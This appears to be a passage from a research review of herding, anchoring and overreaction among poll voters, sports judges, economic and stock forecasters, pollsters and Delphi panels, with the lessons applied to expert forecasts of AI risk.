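Voters learned about half as much from the published poll as they should have. Suppose a voter ranks a team 15th, the poll ranks it 10th, and it wins on Saturday. On average, the voter should have raised it about three places more than a winning team that the voter and the poll ranked the same, but voters raised it only about 1.5 places more. They also adjusted too little when the poll ranked a team lower than they did. If such a team was in the voter's top 15 and won, its rise should have been about two places smaller, but voters reduced it by less than one.

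After losses, voters came closer to the rational response, perhaps because a loss is harder to explain away. Stone and Zafar found no case in which voters followed the poll too closely, and they call the general pattern stubbornness, the opposite of herding. Yet the voters moved toward one another, and a researcher who saw only that movement could easily have reported herding.

Concern for reputation seems to have pulled voters toward the group without overcoming their stubbornness. They followed the poll more closely in 2007 and 2008 than in 2006, as websites began to scrutinise individual ballots. They also made better use of other voters' rankings than of less social information, such as which team had played at home.

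New voters, who have the least secure reputations, followed the poll more closely than voters with several years on the panel, but the evidence for this is weak. The difference appeared only after wins, and years spent in sports journalism had no effect. When Stone and Zafar looked only at people who voted in at least two of the three seasons, one version of the analysis gave the opposite result, with voters ignoring the poll most in their first year.

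### Teams that barely beat expectations

Andrews, Logan and Sinkey (2012), in *Identifying Confirmatory Bias in the Field*, object to comparing voters' ballots with simulated ones. They argue that nobody can reproduce everything a voter knows, so a gap between the two ballots may reflect a flaw in the simulation. They turned instead to the betting market, which offered a situation where a rational response would be obvious without a simulation.

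Before each game, bookmakers publish a spread, the margin by which they expect the favourite to win. If the spread is seven points, a favourite that wins by eight has beaten expectations and one that wins by six has fallen short. The two performances are practically the same, so a rational voter would treat them almost identically.

The three economists studied 417 games, played by 31 prominent teams from 1985 to 2008, that finished within 3.5 points of the spread. Teams that barely beat the spread and teams that barely missed it were alike in every respect the researchers checked, including win rate, points scored and quality of opponents. Yet those that barely beat it gained about 30 more points in the poll than those that barely missed it, as if half of the 60 or so voters had each moved the team up one place without good reason.

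Estimates that allowed for more complicated relationships between performance and poll points were far larger, at 81, 210 and 309 points. Andrews and colleagues attribute their size to overfitting, in which a flexible formula fits random variation in a small sample, so the figure of 30 is the safest. The effect was no smaller late in the season, so voters had not learned to avoid the mistake after a few months of regular results.

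Herding is an unlikely cause because voters send in their ballots at about the same time, before they can see how others have responded to Saturday's games. They may, however, have heard the same television commentary.

The economists' explanation is confirmatory bias, which means treating weak evidence as strong when it supports what one already believes. Voters already think well of any team in their top 25, so trivial good news strengthens that opinion. This resembles the belief entrenchment that He and colleagues measured in language models. But the study compared only ranked teams, so it included none that voters thought poorly of. Voters may instead sort performances into "beat the spread" and "missed it", whatever they thought of the team beforehand. That would still be an error, but one unrelated to their earlier rankings.

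### How long a preseason rank lasts

In the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lessons from a year voting in the AP Top 25 poll* (2025), a sportswriter who joined the panel in 2024 found it "extremely difficult to avoid anchor bias" toward the ranking drawn up in August. Early in the season the writer ranked Michigan 8th and the University of Southern California 16th, then forgave them losses that would have counted heavily against unranked teams. The writer also dropped Southern Methodist University after a three-point loss in the second week and left it out until 20 October, though it went on to reach the national playoff. The writer seems to have overreacted to the loss and then anchored on the new, lower opinion.

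Ballots can also change slowly because voters are often reluctant to move one team above another when both have won that week. Under this informal convention, a team that starts near the top can stay there by not losing. The AP tries to discourage this. According to Stone and Zafar, it tells voters in its guidelines that no rule stops the 16th-ranked team from jumping over the eighth. In 2008 it added an instruction to judge teams on performance and not on preseason speculation.

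Measuring the lasting effect of a preseason rank requires comparing teams that went on to have similar seasons. *The Influence of the AP Preseason College Football Poll* (Rudy, 2014) made a rough version of this comparison, using teams with the same number of losses. The team ranked higher in the preseason usually stayed higher, and most exceptions involved one strong conference. Teams with equal records can still differ in quality because some play much harder schedules.

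In *Wise Crowds*, Goff recalls a more careful study he published in 1996. He found that a team's preseason ranking affected its final ranking even after he accounted for its winning percentage and strength of schedule. In the 1980s polls he analysed, the effect was strong enough to have changed many final rankings and, in at least one year, the choice of national champion.

Albrecht (2009), in *Ranking high*, used polls from 1994 to 2008 to estimate how much a team's preseason rank affects its final rank. His regression predicted final rank from wins, losses, schedule, margins of victory, historical prestige and conference, and then added preseason rank. The coefficient on preseason rank was 0.0539, so two otherwise equal teams that started 20 places apart would finish about one place apart. Membership of a major conference improved a team's final rank by about four places in the model. Albrecht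 concluded that preseason polls do affect the final ranking improperly, but not enough to worry about. The analysis is a blog post that uses a simple linear model, and some teams benefited more than average. The teams that gained most were well known, started between 2nd and 6th, and finished between 9th and 18th, a few places higher than the model predicted.

A small effect in January is compatible with strong anchoring from week to week, because the influence of the first answer shrinks with each revision. In a simple model where a forecaster gives extra weight *λ* to her last answer, her first answer keeps a weight of *λ*<sup>*n*</sup> after *n* revisions. A season with 17 ballots has 16 revisions. If *λ* were 0.83, a voter would move only 17% of the way toward the evidence each week, yet by the last ballot her August opinion would count for just 0.83<sup>16</sup>, or about 5%, which is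 close to Albrecht's figure. The value 0.83 is an illustration, not an estimate, because Stone's voters overreacted to some losses and did not follow such a regular rule.

Preseason ranks may appear to have mattered little in the 2025 season. Texas started first, lost its opening game and had dropped out of the top 25 by October, but recovered to finish 12th. Indiana started 20th, won all 16 of its games and finished as every voter's first choice. Six of the top 15 teams in the August poll were missing from the final one, according to the newsletter Confusion Matrix.

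But Indiana's rise is weak evidence against anchoring. By Albrecht's estimate, starting 19 places behind Texas would have lowered Indiana's January ranking by about one place, and no other team had a record close to Indiana's 16 wins and a championship. Anchoring should matter most when records are similar and voters must rely on impressions. The season does show that voters will completely abandon an August ranking when the results contradict it clearly enough.

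A link between August and January ranks does not by itself show bias, because voters know in August which teams have good players and coaches, and some of that knowledge turns out to be right. Confusion Matrix compared preseason and final orders for the twelve seasons from 2014 to 2025 and found that the August order was better than chance in every season except 2021 and 2022. Among the top 15 teams, though, the 2025 forecast was the worst of the twelve and would have been more accurate in reverse order.

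This complicates Albrecht's result as well. About a dozen games are an imperfect measure of how good a team is, so a rational voter who wants to rank teams by quality should still give a little weight in January to what she knew in August. Some of the one-place effect may therefore be good judgment. But if the ranking is meant to reward performance alone, as the AP's instructions suggest, giving that knowledge any weight is a mistake. While voters disagree about what they are ranking, the data cannot show whether the effect is good judgment or error.

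The committee that chooses teams for the national playoff offers a rough comparison, because it starts meeting later in the season. The New York Times' *No, preseason college football polls don't impact the Playoff like you might think* examined five seasons and found no evidence that preseason ranks had affected the committee's decisions. This fits the idea that delaying a first ranking reduces its influence. But the committee also has different members and a different task, and its members could have read the preseason poll.

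### Judges who see one another's scores

Football voters choose what to read, so researchers can only infer how much the group affects them. In some judged sports, researchers have been able to control what judges learn about each other's scores. *The impact of open feedback on conformity among judges in rope skipping* (Boen, Vanden Auweele and colleagues, 2006) describes a system common in sports that judges score for style. After scoring each performance, the judges learn what scores their colleagues gave it before they score the next.

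In an experiment on this system, 23 certified Flemish judges of women's gymnastics scored the same 30 vaults on video, in panels of up to five. During the first 15 vaults, judges on some panels saw their colleagues' scores after each vault, while judges on other panels did not. For the last 15, the experimenters took this feedback away from some panels that had received it and gave it to some that had not.

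Scores varied less within the panels that received feedback about their colleagues' scores. All the judges watched the same vaults, so the difference is hard to attribute to better evidence about the gymnasts. The panels that lost feedback halfway through continued to agree more closely. The researchers inferred that judges had used their colleagues' scores as information about the right answer. A judge who only wanted to avoid standing out would have had less reason to conform once nobody was comparing scores.

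The experiment shows that feedback made the judges' scores converge, but not that it caused herding. Suppose one judge usually takes off half a point for a step on landing and her colleagues take off a tenth. When she sees their scores, she may realise she has been too strict and adjust her later scores. The panel will then agree more, and its scores may be fairer to gymnasts who happen to get a strict judge. But if her colleagues are the ones who misread the rules, the same adjustment spreads their mistake. Researchers would need to compare the scores with a correct one to tell these cases apart, because the judges agree more in both. The small number of judges also leaves the size of the effect uncertain.

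Judging in judo is more hierarchical than in gymnastics, where judges of equal status each give their own score. A judo referee announces a score, and two lower-ranked judges must correct it publicly if they disagree. Silence counts as agreement. *Judges in judo conform to the referee because of the reactive feedback system* reports an experiment with 20 certified Flemish judges, which found that this procedure discourages them from disagreeing. A similar pressure could arise in a safety review if a senior assessor proposes a risk rating and the others respond only if they object.

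### How far this carries over to AI risk

Persistence could be worse in forecasts of AI risk than in football polls. Football voters get new results every week, which soon contradict a poor August ranking. Someone who estimates the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 may never see a result that plainly contradicts her estimate, and she will also revise it far less often. A *λ* of 0.83 leaves 5% of a first opinion after a football season, but it would leave 69% after three annual surveys, because they allow only two revisions.

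This is an inference from differences between the two settings, and no study has measured the same kind of persistence in both. A football voter has last week's ballot in front of her, while a researcher may have forgotten what she told a survey a year ago, and this difference counts against the inference.

The football results also give reason to expect overreaction in assessments of AI risk. A surprising new model or a widely reported accident is conspicuous, like a top team's defeat, and forecasters could respond to it too strongly while neglecting less striking evidence that builds up slowly. Unlike in football, no final ranking will later show that they overreacted.

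Stone and Zafar warn that the voters they studied may be stubborn because they are experts, and that people with less experience or more at stake professionally might conform instead. AI researchers are experts on the technology, but few have much practice forecasting its social effects, so they could either hold to their own estimates or conform to one another's.

The gymnastics experiment suggests that when a panel surveys the same people again, collecting their estimates privately may not make them independent. Panelists who saw the group's answers in an earlier wave may still be using what they learned, as the judges did after the feedback stopped.

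## Economic forecasters, analysts and pollsters

Economists, stock analysts and pollsters forecast for a living, so they have more to lose from being wrong than sports journalists do when they cast ballots. Within weeks or months, anyone can compare their forecasts with an official statistic, a company's earnings or an election result. Researchers can therefore check whether larger or smaller revisions would have made the forecasts more accurate.

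### Forecasts that stay near the last figure

Nordhaus found that revisions to economic and energy forecasts tended to continue in the same direction, which showed that forecasters were slow to adjust but did not explain why. In *Anchoring Bias in Consensus Forecasts and Its Effect on Market Prices*, Campbell and Sharpe (2009) tested one possible reason, that forecasters anchor on the last published value. They studied monthly economic statistics from 1990 to 2006, using consensus forecasts, which combine many individual forecasts into one number.

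Suppose retail sales grew by 0.2% last month and the evidence supports 1.0% for this month. A forecaster who gives last month's figure a weight of one quarter will predict 0.8%. Her forecast is 0.6 points above last month's figure, and on average the true figure will be another 0.2 points higher. Anyone could predict her error by taking a third of the gap between her forecast and last month's figure. If forecasters didn't anchor, that gap would not help predict their errors.

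Campbell and Sharpe found significant evidence of anchoring in consensus forecasts of a broad range of statistics. Bond traders seem to have known about this bias, because bond yields reacted only to the part of the forecast error that anchoring could not predict, as if traders had already corrected the consensus. Readers can make the same correction if they have seen enough past errors to know how large the bias is, but nobody has such a record for long-range AI forecasts.

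The anchor in this study is the last published value rather than the forecaster's own last answer. The nearest equivalent in AI is forecasting next year's score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI systems, because the latest score is an obvious starting point. The study does not establish whether individual forecasters anchor, since a consensus can also lag when its members merely have different information.

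### Excitable forecasters and a sluggish consensus

Coibion and Gorodnichenko found this kind of lag in professional forecasts from the United States and other countries. In their main test on US inflation, when the consensus forecast rose by one percentage point, inflation later averaged about 1.2 points above the new consensus. The newsletter Modeling an Unforeseeable Future quotes their conclusion that such errors reflect limited information and are "unlikely to be driven by departures from rationality".

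In *Overreaction in Macroeconomic Expectations* (2020), Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues applied the same method to individual forecasters as well as to the consensus. They found that individuals typically overreacted to their own news, while the consensus underreacted to the average news.

Both findings can hold at once, because individual forecasters can overreact to new information while their consensus underreacts. Suppose many forecasters expect inflation of 2%, but it is heading for 4%. Each sees a different, unreliable signal of future inflation. The signals average 4% but vary so much that each forecaster should move only a quarter of the way toward her own. Instead, they all move 40% of the way. A forecaster whose signal is 8% raises her forecast to 4.4%, when only 3.5% was justified. Another, whose signal is 0%, cuts his to 1.2%, when 1.5% was justified. Both overreact, but the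 errors in the signals cancel out in the average, so the consensus rises only to 2.8%, still far below 4%.

If these forecasters had all reacted correctly, the consensus would have reached only 2.5%. Training them to overreact less would make each of them more accurate on average but the consensus less accurate, unless whoever combines the forecasts also corrects for the lag.

Economists still disagree about whether individual forecasters overreact or underreact to new information. Fuhrer, in a paper for the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, examined individual answers to two surveys of professional forecasters and one of consumers. His most robust finding was that respondents significantly underreacted, the opposite of what Bordalo and colleagues found. Sung (2021), in *Macroeconomic Expectations and Cognitive Noise*, accepts that individuals revise too much but attributes this to unsystematic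 errors in processing new information and remembering old information. Memory errors could matter more for AI experts who answer a survey once a year than for economists who forecast every quarter.

The consensus, or average forecast, can also change gradually when individual forecasts don't. In *Lumpy Forecasts*, Baley and Turén (2024) found that professional forecasters rarely changed their inflation forecasts, but made large changes when they did. Suppose ten forecasters should all move from 2% to 4%, and a different two make the full change each month. The consensus rises by 0.4 points a month for five months, as it might if all ten were revising gradually. Baley and Turén explain the pattern with a model in which every revision carries a fixed penalty and forecasters also care about the consensus. People who publish AI timelines may be similarly deterred from revising them, because they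 have to redo an analysis and explain the change.

### Small steps by good forecasters

Small revisions are not in themselves a sign of anchoring. The best evidence comes from a US government forecasting tournament on world politics that ran from 2011 to 2015. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 of its participants, who worked alone, could not see one another's forecasts and could revise whenever they liked. The 481 questions typically stayed open for about three months.

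The average participant made an initial forecast on each question and revised it once, by 20 percentage points. The researchers grouped participants by how often and how far they revised, then scored each group on questions they had not used to form the groups. They used the Brier score, which measures the squared error of a probability and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). Participants who made frequent, small revisions scored 0.292, and those who made rare, large ones scored 0.432.

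The small steps do not seem to explain most of this advantage. People who moved in small steps had better first forecasts, so they had less to correct. Frequent revisers started no better than anyone else but had improved more by the end. Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated the forecasts as if each person had moved up to 30% less or 30% more at every revision. Smaller steps made the final forecasts up to 4% worse, while larger ones improved them by only about 0.3%. Participants therefore underreacted slightly on average.

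The same forecasts also moved too much on average, according to the test that compares movement in beliefs with the fall in uncertainty. Only people who revised in small steps moved by about the right amount. These results are compatible if people revise back and forth in response to unimportant news and still end up short of where the evidence points.

Re-entering an old forecast was a worse sign for accuracy than changing it slightly. About 19% of forecasts repeated the person's previous number, and people who did this more often were somewhat less accurate. Some may have anchored on their earlier number, while others may have checked the news and found nothing new.

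An hour of randomly assigned training improved accuracy by about 8 to 10% and made revisions 12% smaller. The course taught people to begin with how often similar events had happened and to combine several sources, which probably gave them better starting points. It did not recommend small revisions.

These results may not carry over to AI. Atanasov and colleagues warn that large revisions may be more appropriate where large shifts are common. A new AI system that does what forecasters had thought was ten years away would justify a large revision. But a forecaster who shifts their AI timeline by a few months each quarter may be updating the way good forecasters do.

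### Stock analysts who copy and stock analysts who exaggerate

Stock analysts forecast company profits and can see the consensus forecast. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, found that inexperienced analysts were more likely than experienced ones to lose their jobs over inaccurate forecasts. Among analysts of similar accuracy, inexperienced ones were also more likely to lose their jobs over bold forecasts, meaning those far from the consensus. Scharfstein and Stein's theory of reputational herding describes this danger.

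Younger analysts behaved accordingly. In an earlier version of the study, they stayed closer to the consensus than older analysts and tended to publish later. But a forecast near the consensus is not necessarily copied. A beginner may have little information of her own, so she would be right to stay close. *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting* (Clement and Tse, 2005) found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they had been accurate before, had more experience or worked for a large brokerage, and less likely if they covered many industries. Job security may explain some of this boldness, but accurate specialists also have more reason to trust their own forecasts.

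Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati (2006), in *Who herds?*, got around this problem by checking whether the company's actual earnings fell above or below each forecast. Suppose the consensus is $2.00 a share and an analyst's best estimate is $2.20. If she forecasts $2.20, earnings are as likely to come in above her forecast as below it. If she herds and forecasts $2.10, they will usually come in above it. If she exaggerates and forecasts $2.30, they will usually come in below it. The test doesn't require an estimate of how much she knows, because an honest forecast is equally likely to be too high or too low, however far it is from the consensus.

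The test also has to allow for surprises that affect every company, so Bernhardt and colleagues average the share of above-consensus forecasts that turn out too high with the share of below-consensus forecasts that turn out too low. In an unexpected boom, the first share might drop from 50% to 40%, but the second would rise to about 60%, leaving the average at 50%. An average below 50% indicates herding, and one above 50% indicates exaggeration.

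They found that when an analyst's information put her above the consensus, she tended to publish a number that was too high, and when it put her below, one that was too low. Economists call this anti-herding, which means stating a judgment that is further from other people's than one's information justifies.

This pattern need not be strategic. The forecasters in Bordalo and colleagues' study who overreacted to their own news would produce it even if they had never looked at the consensus. The result is also compatible with the job-loss study, because young analysts could exaggerate less than older ones without herding on balance.

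Other tests do find herding among analysts. *Do financial analysts herd* also covers earnings forecasts. It relies on a theoretical result that forecasts bunch more tightly as the number of forecasters grows only if each forecaster gains by being near the others. Its evidence supports an incentive to herd. *Do Analysts Herd?* examines recommendations to buy or sell shares. Prices responded more strongly to new recommendations that moved away from the consensus than to those that moved closer, which suggests that investors discount agreement because they expect some copying. In *Analyst herding-whether, why, and when?*, Reveley, Shanaev and colleagues found herding in British analysts' predictions of share prices from 2008 to 2020, especially for companies covered by at least five analysts.

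The type of forecast may explain part of the disagreement. Companies soon publish their earnings, so an analyst who is right against the crowd gets quick credit. Recommendations are harder to mark as right or wrong, so analysts have more reason to protect themselves by agreeing with others. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the evidence on earnings forecasts is divided. If it is partly right, herding in estimates of catastrophic AI risk should resemble herding in recommendations more than in earnings forecasts, because those estimates are also hard to check.

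### Polls that agree too closely

Herding can also be detected in polls, because chance should make their results differ by a predictable amount. Before the 2024 US presidential election, NBC10 Boston's *A lot of state poll results show ties* (2024) examined 321 polls from seven closely fought states, with an average of 863 voters per poll. In a tied race, the gap between the candidates in random samples of that size has a standard error (the typical size of a chance error) of 100/√863, or 3.4 percentage points. About one poll in ten, or around 32 of the 321, should therefore show a gap that rounds to more than 5 points, but only nine did.

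The American poll analyst Nate Silver made a similar calculation and accused pollsters of herding. According to the British magazine Prospect, he put the odds of such bunching at one in 9.5 trillion. The magazine objects that modern polls are models, not random samples.

Adjusting samples to match past votes can greatly reduce the differences between polls, even without herding. Suppose voters split evenly between two parties at the last election, and 95% of each party's supporters will vote the same way again. A pollster can adjust her sample so that exactly half of it voted for each party last time. Chance then affects only how many people in the sample have switched, and the standard error of the gap between the parties falls from 3.4 points to 1.5. Polls would almost never show a gap of more than 5 points, even if no pollster had seen anyone else's results.

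The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR, 2025) examined the same election. In the closely fought states, polls typically differed from their state's average by 2.3 points, down from 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. To test for herding, the association's task force compared each poll with other firms' polls from the week before and the week after. Pollsters can copy only earlier results, so a herding firm's polls should be closer to the earlier ones. Only one firm's polls were significantly closer to them.

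The task force also made its own adjustments to the pollsters' raw data. Among samples that recorded past votes, the errors had a standard deviation of 7.5 points before adjustment. Applying the same demographic adjustments to every sample cut this to 5.2 points, close to the 4.8 points that the firms' own methods produced. AAPOR concluded that the polls agreed mainly because the firms used similar methods, not because they herded.

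This is good evidence against widespread copying, but the before-and-after test is weak when a race hardly changes, as in October 2024. If the average is the same in both weeks, a pollster who copies last week's average will also be close to next week's. The task force also could not examine polls that firms chose not to publish.

The polls agreed with one another but still shared an error. They were more accurate than in 2020, but those from the last two weeks overstated the Democrats' lead by 2.7 points on average. It was the third presidential election in a row in which polls underestimated Republicans. AI researchers who extrapolate from the same few trends could likewise agree closely and share an error without copying anyone.

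Research Live's *‘Unrepresentative’ samples led to Australian polling ‘failure', finds inquiry* (2020) reports that every national poll during Australia's 2019 election campaign put the Labor party ahead, but Labor lost. Mark the Ballot's *My initial approach to testing for under-dispersion* (2019) compared the spread of 16 polls with the spread expected from random sampling and found that independent samples would agree so closely only once in 108,282 elections. An industry inquiry attributed the error to unrepresentative samples but, as Mark the Ballot (2020) notes, could not rule out that herding caused the agreement. The pollsters had not shared their raw data. In the United States, 24 firms shared theirs, and the task force needed that data to test its explanation.

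### Who gains by agreeing and who gains by standing out

People have the most reason to copy others when being wrong alone harms them more than being wrong along with everyone else. Young analysts were in this position, and so is a small polling firm that could lose clients over one freak result. Among AI experts, junior researchers whose supervisors hold strong views probably come closest, while senior researchers with permanent posts have less to fear.

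Forecasters have an incentive to exaggerate when rewards go to whoever stands out. Suppose nine forecasters say that an AI milestone will arrive in 2040, and a prize goes to the closest answer. A tenth who believes 2038 can say 2030 and win outright if the milestone arrives before 2035. Her honest answer would win outright if it arrived before 2039, but another contestant may already have chosen 2037, leaving her almost no dates on which she would win. An extreme answer becomes more valuable as more forecasters crowd the middle. The politics tournament used a scoring rule that rewards honest probabilities, but it also published a list of the fifty most accurate people in each group, which could have tempted some to gamble on extreme answers.

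People who publish AI timelines under their own names compete for attention, and an unusual date attracts more of it than a typical one. Their forecasts are also unlikely to be tested soon. Both conditions favour exaggeration, although a forecaster who wants governments to take her seriously may prefer to stay close to respected colleagues' estimates.

Employers can reward forecasters for giving a particular answer. Hong and Kubik (2003), in *Analyzing the Analysts*, found that among equally accurate analysts, those more optimistic than the consensus were more likely to make favourable career moves. Accuracy mattered less and optimism more for analysts covering shares that their own firm was helping to sell. Staff at AI companies may face similar pressure when they forecast how capable or safe their employer's products will be.

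No study has measured how forecasts affect AI experts' careers, so the comparison with analysts only suggests possibilities to test. Published AI forecasts could be further apart than the forecasters' real beliefs, while forecasts that junior staff give under their own names could be closer together than their real beliefs.

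## Experiments in which people see the group's answer and revise

Unlike researchers who study economic forecasters, experimenters can decide who sees the group's answer and when. If they also know the right answers, they can check separately whether the estimates converged and whether the estimates became more accurate.

### The first Delphi studies

The Delphi method began with a RAND study in which experts estimated how many atomic bombs the Soviet Union would need to cripple the United States, a number nobody could check. Dalkey and Helmer (1963) describe the study in *An Experimental Application of the DELPHI Method to the Use of Experts*. The panel consisted of four economists, a specialist in physical vulnerability, a systems analyst and an electronics engineer, according to heise online's *Zahlen, bitte! Nuclear destruction of the USA with up to 360 bombs*.

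The experts' first estimates ran from 50 to 5,000 bombs, a hundredfold spread, and their last ran from 167 to 360, about a twofold spread. But the feedback included facts and considerations that other panelists thought relevant, so the experts may have been learning rather than just following the group. There was no true figure to compare against, so nobody could tell whether the narrower range was also more accurate.

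The standard procedure also makes agreeing easier than disagreeing. In *Systematic Use of Expert Opinions*, Helmer-Hirschberg (1967), the same Helmer under his full surname, explains that organisers ask people whose answers fall outside the middle half of the group's to defend or reconsider them. People near the median don't have to defend theirs, so a busy expert could move toward the group just to avoid writing a justification.

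Dalkey's later experiments, reported in *The Delphi Method* (1969), used questions with known answers. Students answered questions such as how many telephones were in use in Africa in 1965, without looking anything up. Between rounds they saw the group's median and the two quartiles, which mark off the middle half of the answers. In the basic version, only those figures or second thoughts could lead them to change their answers.

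The students' highest first answer was sometimes 10,000 times the lowest. Their answers then converged, and the group's median became more accurate more often than not, but accuracy improved much less than the spread narrowed. In one experiment, 23 people answered 20 questions. After they saw the group's figures, the median was more accurate on eight questions, less accurate on four and unchanged on eight.

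Individual students' answers improved far more than the group's did, largely because students with extreme first answers moved toward the median. Such a gap is expected under the diversity prediction theorem when people move toward the middle.

Dalkey also examined whether agreement is a sign of accuracy. In the first round, groups whose estimates agreed more closely were closer to the truth on average, and the typical error rose in proportion to the spread. But the correlation between spread and error was only 0.26, so agreement was a poor guide to accuracy on any single question. The groups' errors were also larger than chance alone would produce, so members must have shared some mistakes. These results all concern estimates that people made before they saw anyone else's, so if feedback halves the spread, it would be wrong to conclude that the error has halved too.

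### False feedback

Experimenters can measure how much a group's answer influences people by showing them a false one. The transport researchers Scheibe, Skutsch and Schofer did this in the 1970s with 21 students who were planning an imaginary transport link between a city centre and its new suburbs. Over four rounds, the students rated the importance of nine goals on a nine-point scale, and after each round they saw the distribution of the group's ratings. For the goal of keeping costs low, the researchers secretly replaced the first round's results with false ones that had a very different average.

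In the next round, several students moved away from the group's real average and toward the false one. The organisers then showed them the real ratings from that round, and by the third round most of the false result's effect had disappeared. The ratings looked much as they had at the start, apart from a slight but lasting downward shift. There was no comparison group that saw only accurate results, so the cause of that shift is unclear.

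The students had no reason to suspect that the ratings were false, so some response to them may have been sensible. But other people's opinions are weaker evidence about how much a goal should matter than about how many telephones there are in Africa, so the students' response looks more like herding than learning.

The students who stayed closest to the group's most common rating were less satisfied with the exercise. The three researchers worried that anonymity had let people give in "only on paper" while keeping their original views. If so, a panel can report agreement when its members still disagree.

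A later experiment on 60 US Air Force officers had better controls. The officers responded to 30 factual statements over several rounds. Half the officers saw false group results for 15 statements and the other half saw them for the remaining 15, so each half served as a comparison for the other. The false results pulled the officers' answers toward the values the experimenter had chosen, and extra rounds made the effect stronger. Another experimenter asked people with a good background in mathematics to estimate the areas of irregular shapes. Most of them moved toward a false group answer despite their competence at the task.

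### What the reviews found

Reviewers agree that Delphi panels converge but have disagreed about whether they become more accurate. In *Delphi Assessment*, Sackman (1974) called the conventional method unreliable and scientifically unvalidated. In *An Evaluation of Delphi*, Woudenberg (1991) found no evidence that it was more accurate than other ways of collecting judgments. He also concluded that panels reached consensus mainly because people conformed to the group statistics they saw, not because information had spread.

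Rowe and Wright (1999), in *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool*, came to a more favourable conclusion. They compared Delphi panels with "statistical groups", in which people answer separately and a researcher combines their estimates. The Delphi panels were more accurate in 12 studies, less accurate in two and tied in two. Compared with groups that talked freely, Delphi panels were more accurate five times, less accurate once and tied twice. They had no consistent advantage over other structured procedures.

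The comparison with statistical groups matters most here because it shows whether people gain anything from seeing the group's answer. Groups that saw it did better in twelve of sixteen studies, which suggests that people usually do gain. But this count does not show how large the gains were, and *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, which accompanied the review, warns that validation studies are few and often leave out relevant conditions.

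Social pressure could be why people converge, as Woudenberg argues, even if their accuracy improves, as Rowe and Wright argue. If the people who know least are the most willing to conform, social pressure will improve the group's answer. In *Improving the Delphi process*, Bolger and Wright argue that panelists feel pulled toward consensus even when they are anonymous, and that they may treat a colleague's confidence as a sign of expertise when it only reflects status.

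### Crowds that see one another's estimates

More recent experiments have tested the "wisdom of crowds", the finding that the average of many independent guesses is often more accurate than most of the guesses. In *How Social Influence Can Undermine the Wisdom of Crowd Effect*, Jan Lorenz and colleagues (2011) tested whether this still holds when people see one another's answers. They divided 144 students in Zurich into groups of twelve. Each student gave five estimates for each of six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as the number of murders recorded in a year. Depending on the question, students saw nothing between estimates, the group's average, or everyone's individual answers. The researchers paid them for accuracy, so they had no financial reason to conform for its own sake.

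Both kinds of feedback reduced the diversity of the estimates without making the group's answer significantly more accurate. As the range narrowed, the truth tended to end up near its edge or outside it, so the final range was a less reliable guide to what was plausible than the first-round range. The students nevertheless became more confident. With only twelve groups, the experiment could have missed a modest improvement in accuracy, but the loss of diversity and the unjustified confidence were clear.

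*Network Dynamics of Social Influence in the Wisdom of Crowds* (Becker, Brackbill and Centola, 2017) did report an improvement. The researchers recruited 1,360 people online, placed them in groups of 40 and asked them to estimate quantities from pictures, such as the calories in a plate of food. Each person answered alone and then revised twice. In some groups, each person saw the average answer of the same number of neighbours. In others, one person was at the centre and everyone else saw that person's answer. Comparison groups revised without seeing anyone else's answers.

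In the groups without a centre, people's answers became more similar, as they had in Zurich, but the group's average also became more accurate. In the groups with a central person, the average moved toward that person's answer, so it improved or worsened depending on whether that answer lay in the direction of the truth. The researchers attribute the improvement in the decentralised groups to people with more accurate first answers revising less, which gave their answers more influence on everyone else's.

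### Popular comments and popular songs

On many websites, people see a running total of earlier opinions before adding their own. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) tested whether a single vote could affect that total on a news site where users vote comments up or down. Over five months and 101,281 comments, they gave a random selection an initial up-vote and a smaller selection an initial down-vote.

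A false up-vote made the first person to see a comment 32% more likely to up-vote it, and raised the comment's final rating by 25% on average. False down-votes had no such lasting effect, because other users tended to correct them with up-votes. The false votes were random, so they contained no information about the comments, and the higher final ratings were a mistake by the group. Individual voters were less clearly mistaken, since each could reasonably assume that the earlier vote was genuine.

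Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) studied the same process in the Music Lab, an online music market they built. More than 14,000 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. The researchers randomly sent each visitor to one of several separate copies of the market. In each of two experiments, one copy showed no information about other people's choices, and eight showed how many times earlier visitors to that copy had downloaded each song.

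Because the eight copies started out identical, any large differences between them had to come from chance and from people's influence on one another. One song that came 26th when visitors chose independently finished first in one copy and 40th in another. A researcher who had seen only one copy might have taken its top song for the best. Success was also more unequal when visitors saw download counts. Listing songs in order of popularity increased both this inequality and the differences between copies.

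The songs' own appeal still influenced visitors' choices, increasingly so over time. Van de Rijt later reanalysed the data by splitting each market's history in half and comparing both halves with the market in which visitors chose independently. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) reports his finding that later choices matched the independent ranking more closely than earlier ones did. The paper applies the same test to language models, which were less able to make this slow correction.

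This correction makes sense because visitors heard each song before deciding whether to download it, although they may have chosen which songs to play by popularity. New evidence about quality therefore kept entering the market. An information cascade lacks this source of correction. Someone who reads that the median expert gives AI catastrophe a 5% chance can study the arguments, but she can't check the estimate as directly as a visitor could judge a song by playing it.

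### Small groups that agree on an answer

The most striking evidence that influence can improve estimates comes from groups that talked. *Aggregated Knowledge from a Small Number of Debates Outperforms the Wisdom of Large Crowds* (Navajas et al., 2018) describes an experiment with 5,180 people at a live event in Buenos Aires. People first gave their own answers to general-knowledge questions, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. They then formed groups of five, discussed some of the questions and tried to agree on an answer to each. Finally, they revised their individual estimates.

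The average of the groups' agreed answers was considerably more accurate than the average of the independent ones. Averaging the answers of as few as four groups, or twenty people, gave a better estimate than averaging those of the thousands of individuals in the audience. Researchers have since replicated the human result in several settings, according to *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (Barrera-Lemarchand, Sigman and Navajas, 2026), which tested the idea on language models.

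The groups had no contact with one another, so a persuasive person with a wrong answer could mislead four people at most. If all twenty people had talked together, that person could have misled everyone else. The experiment therefore supports discussion within small groups whose answers remain independent, but it gives no reason to think that one large panel should talk until it agrees.

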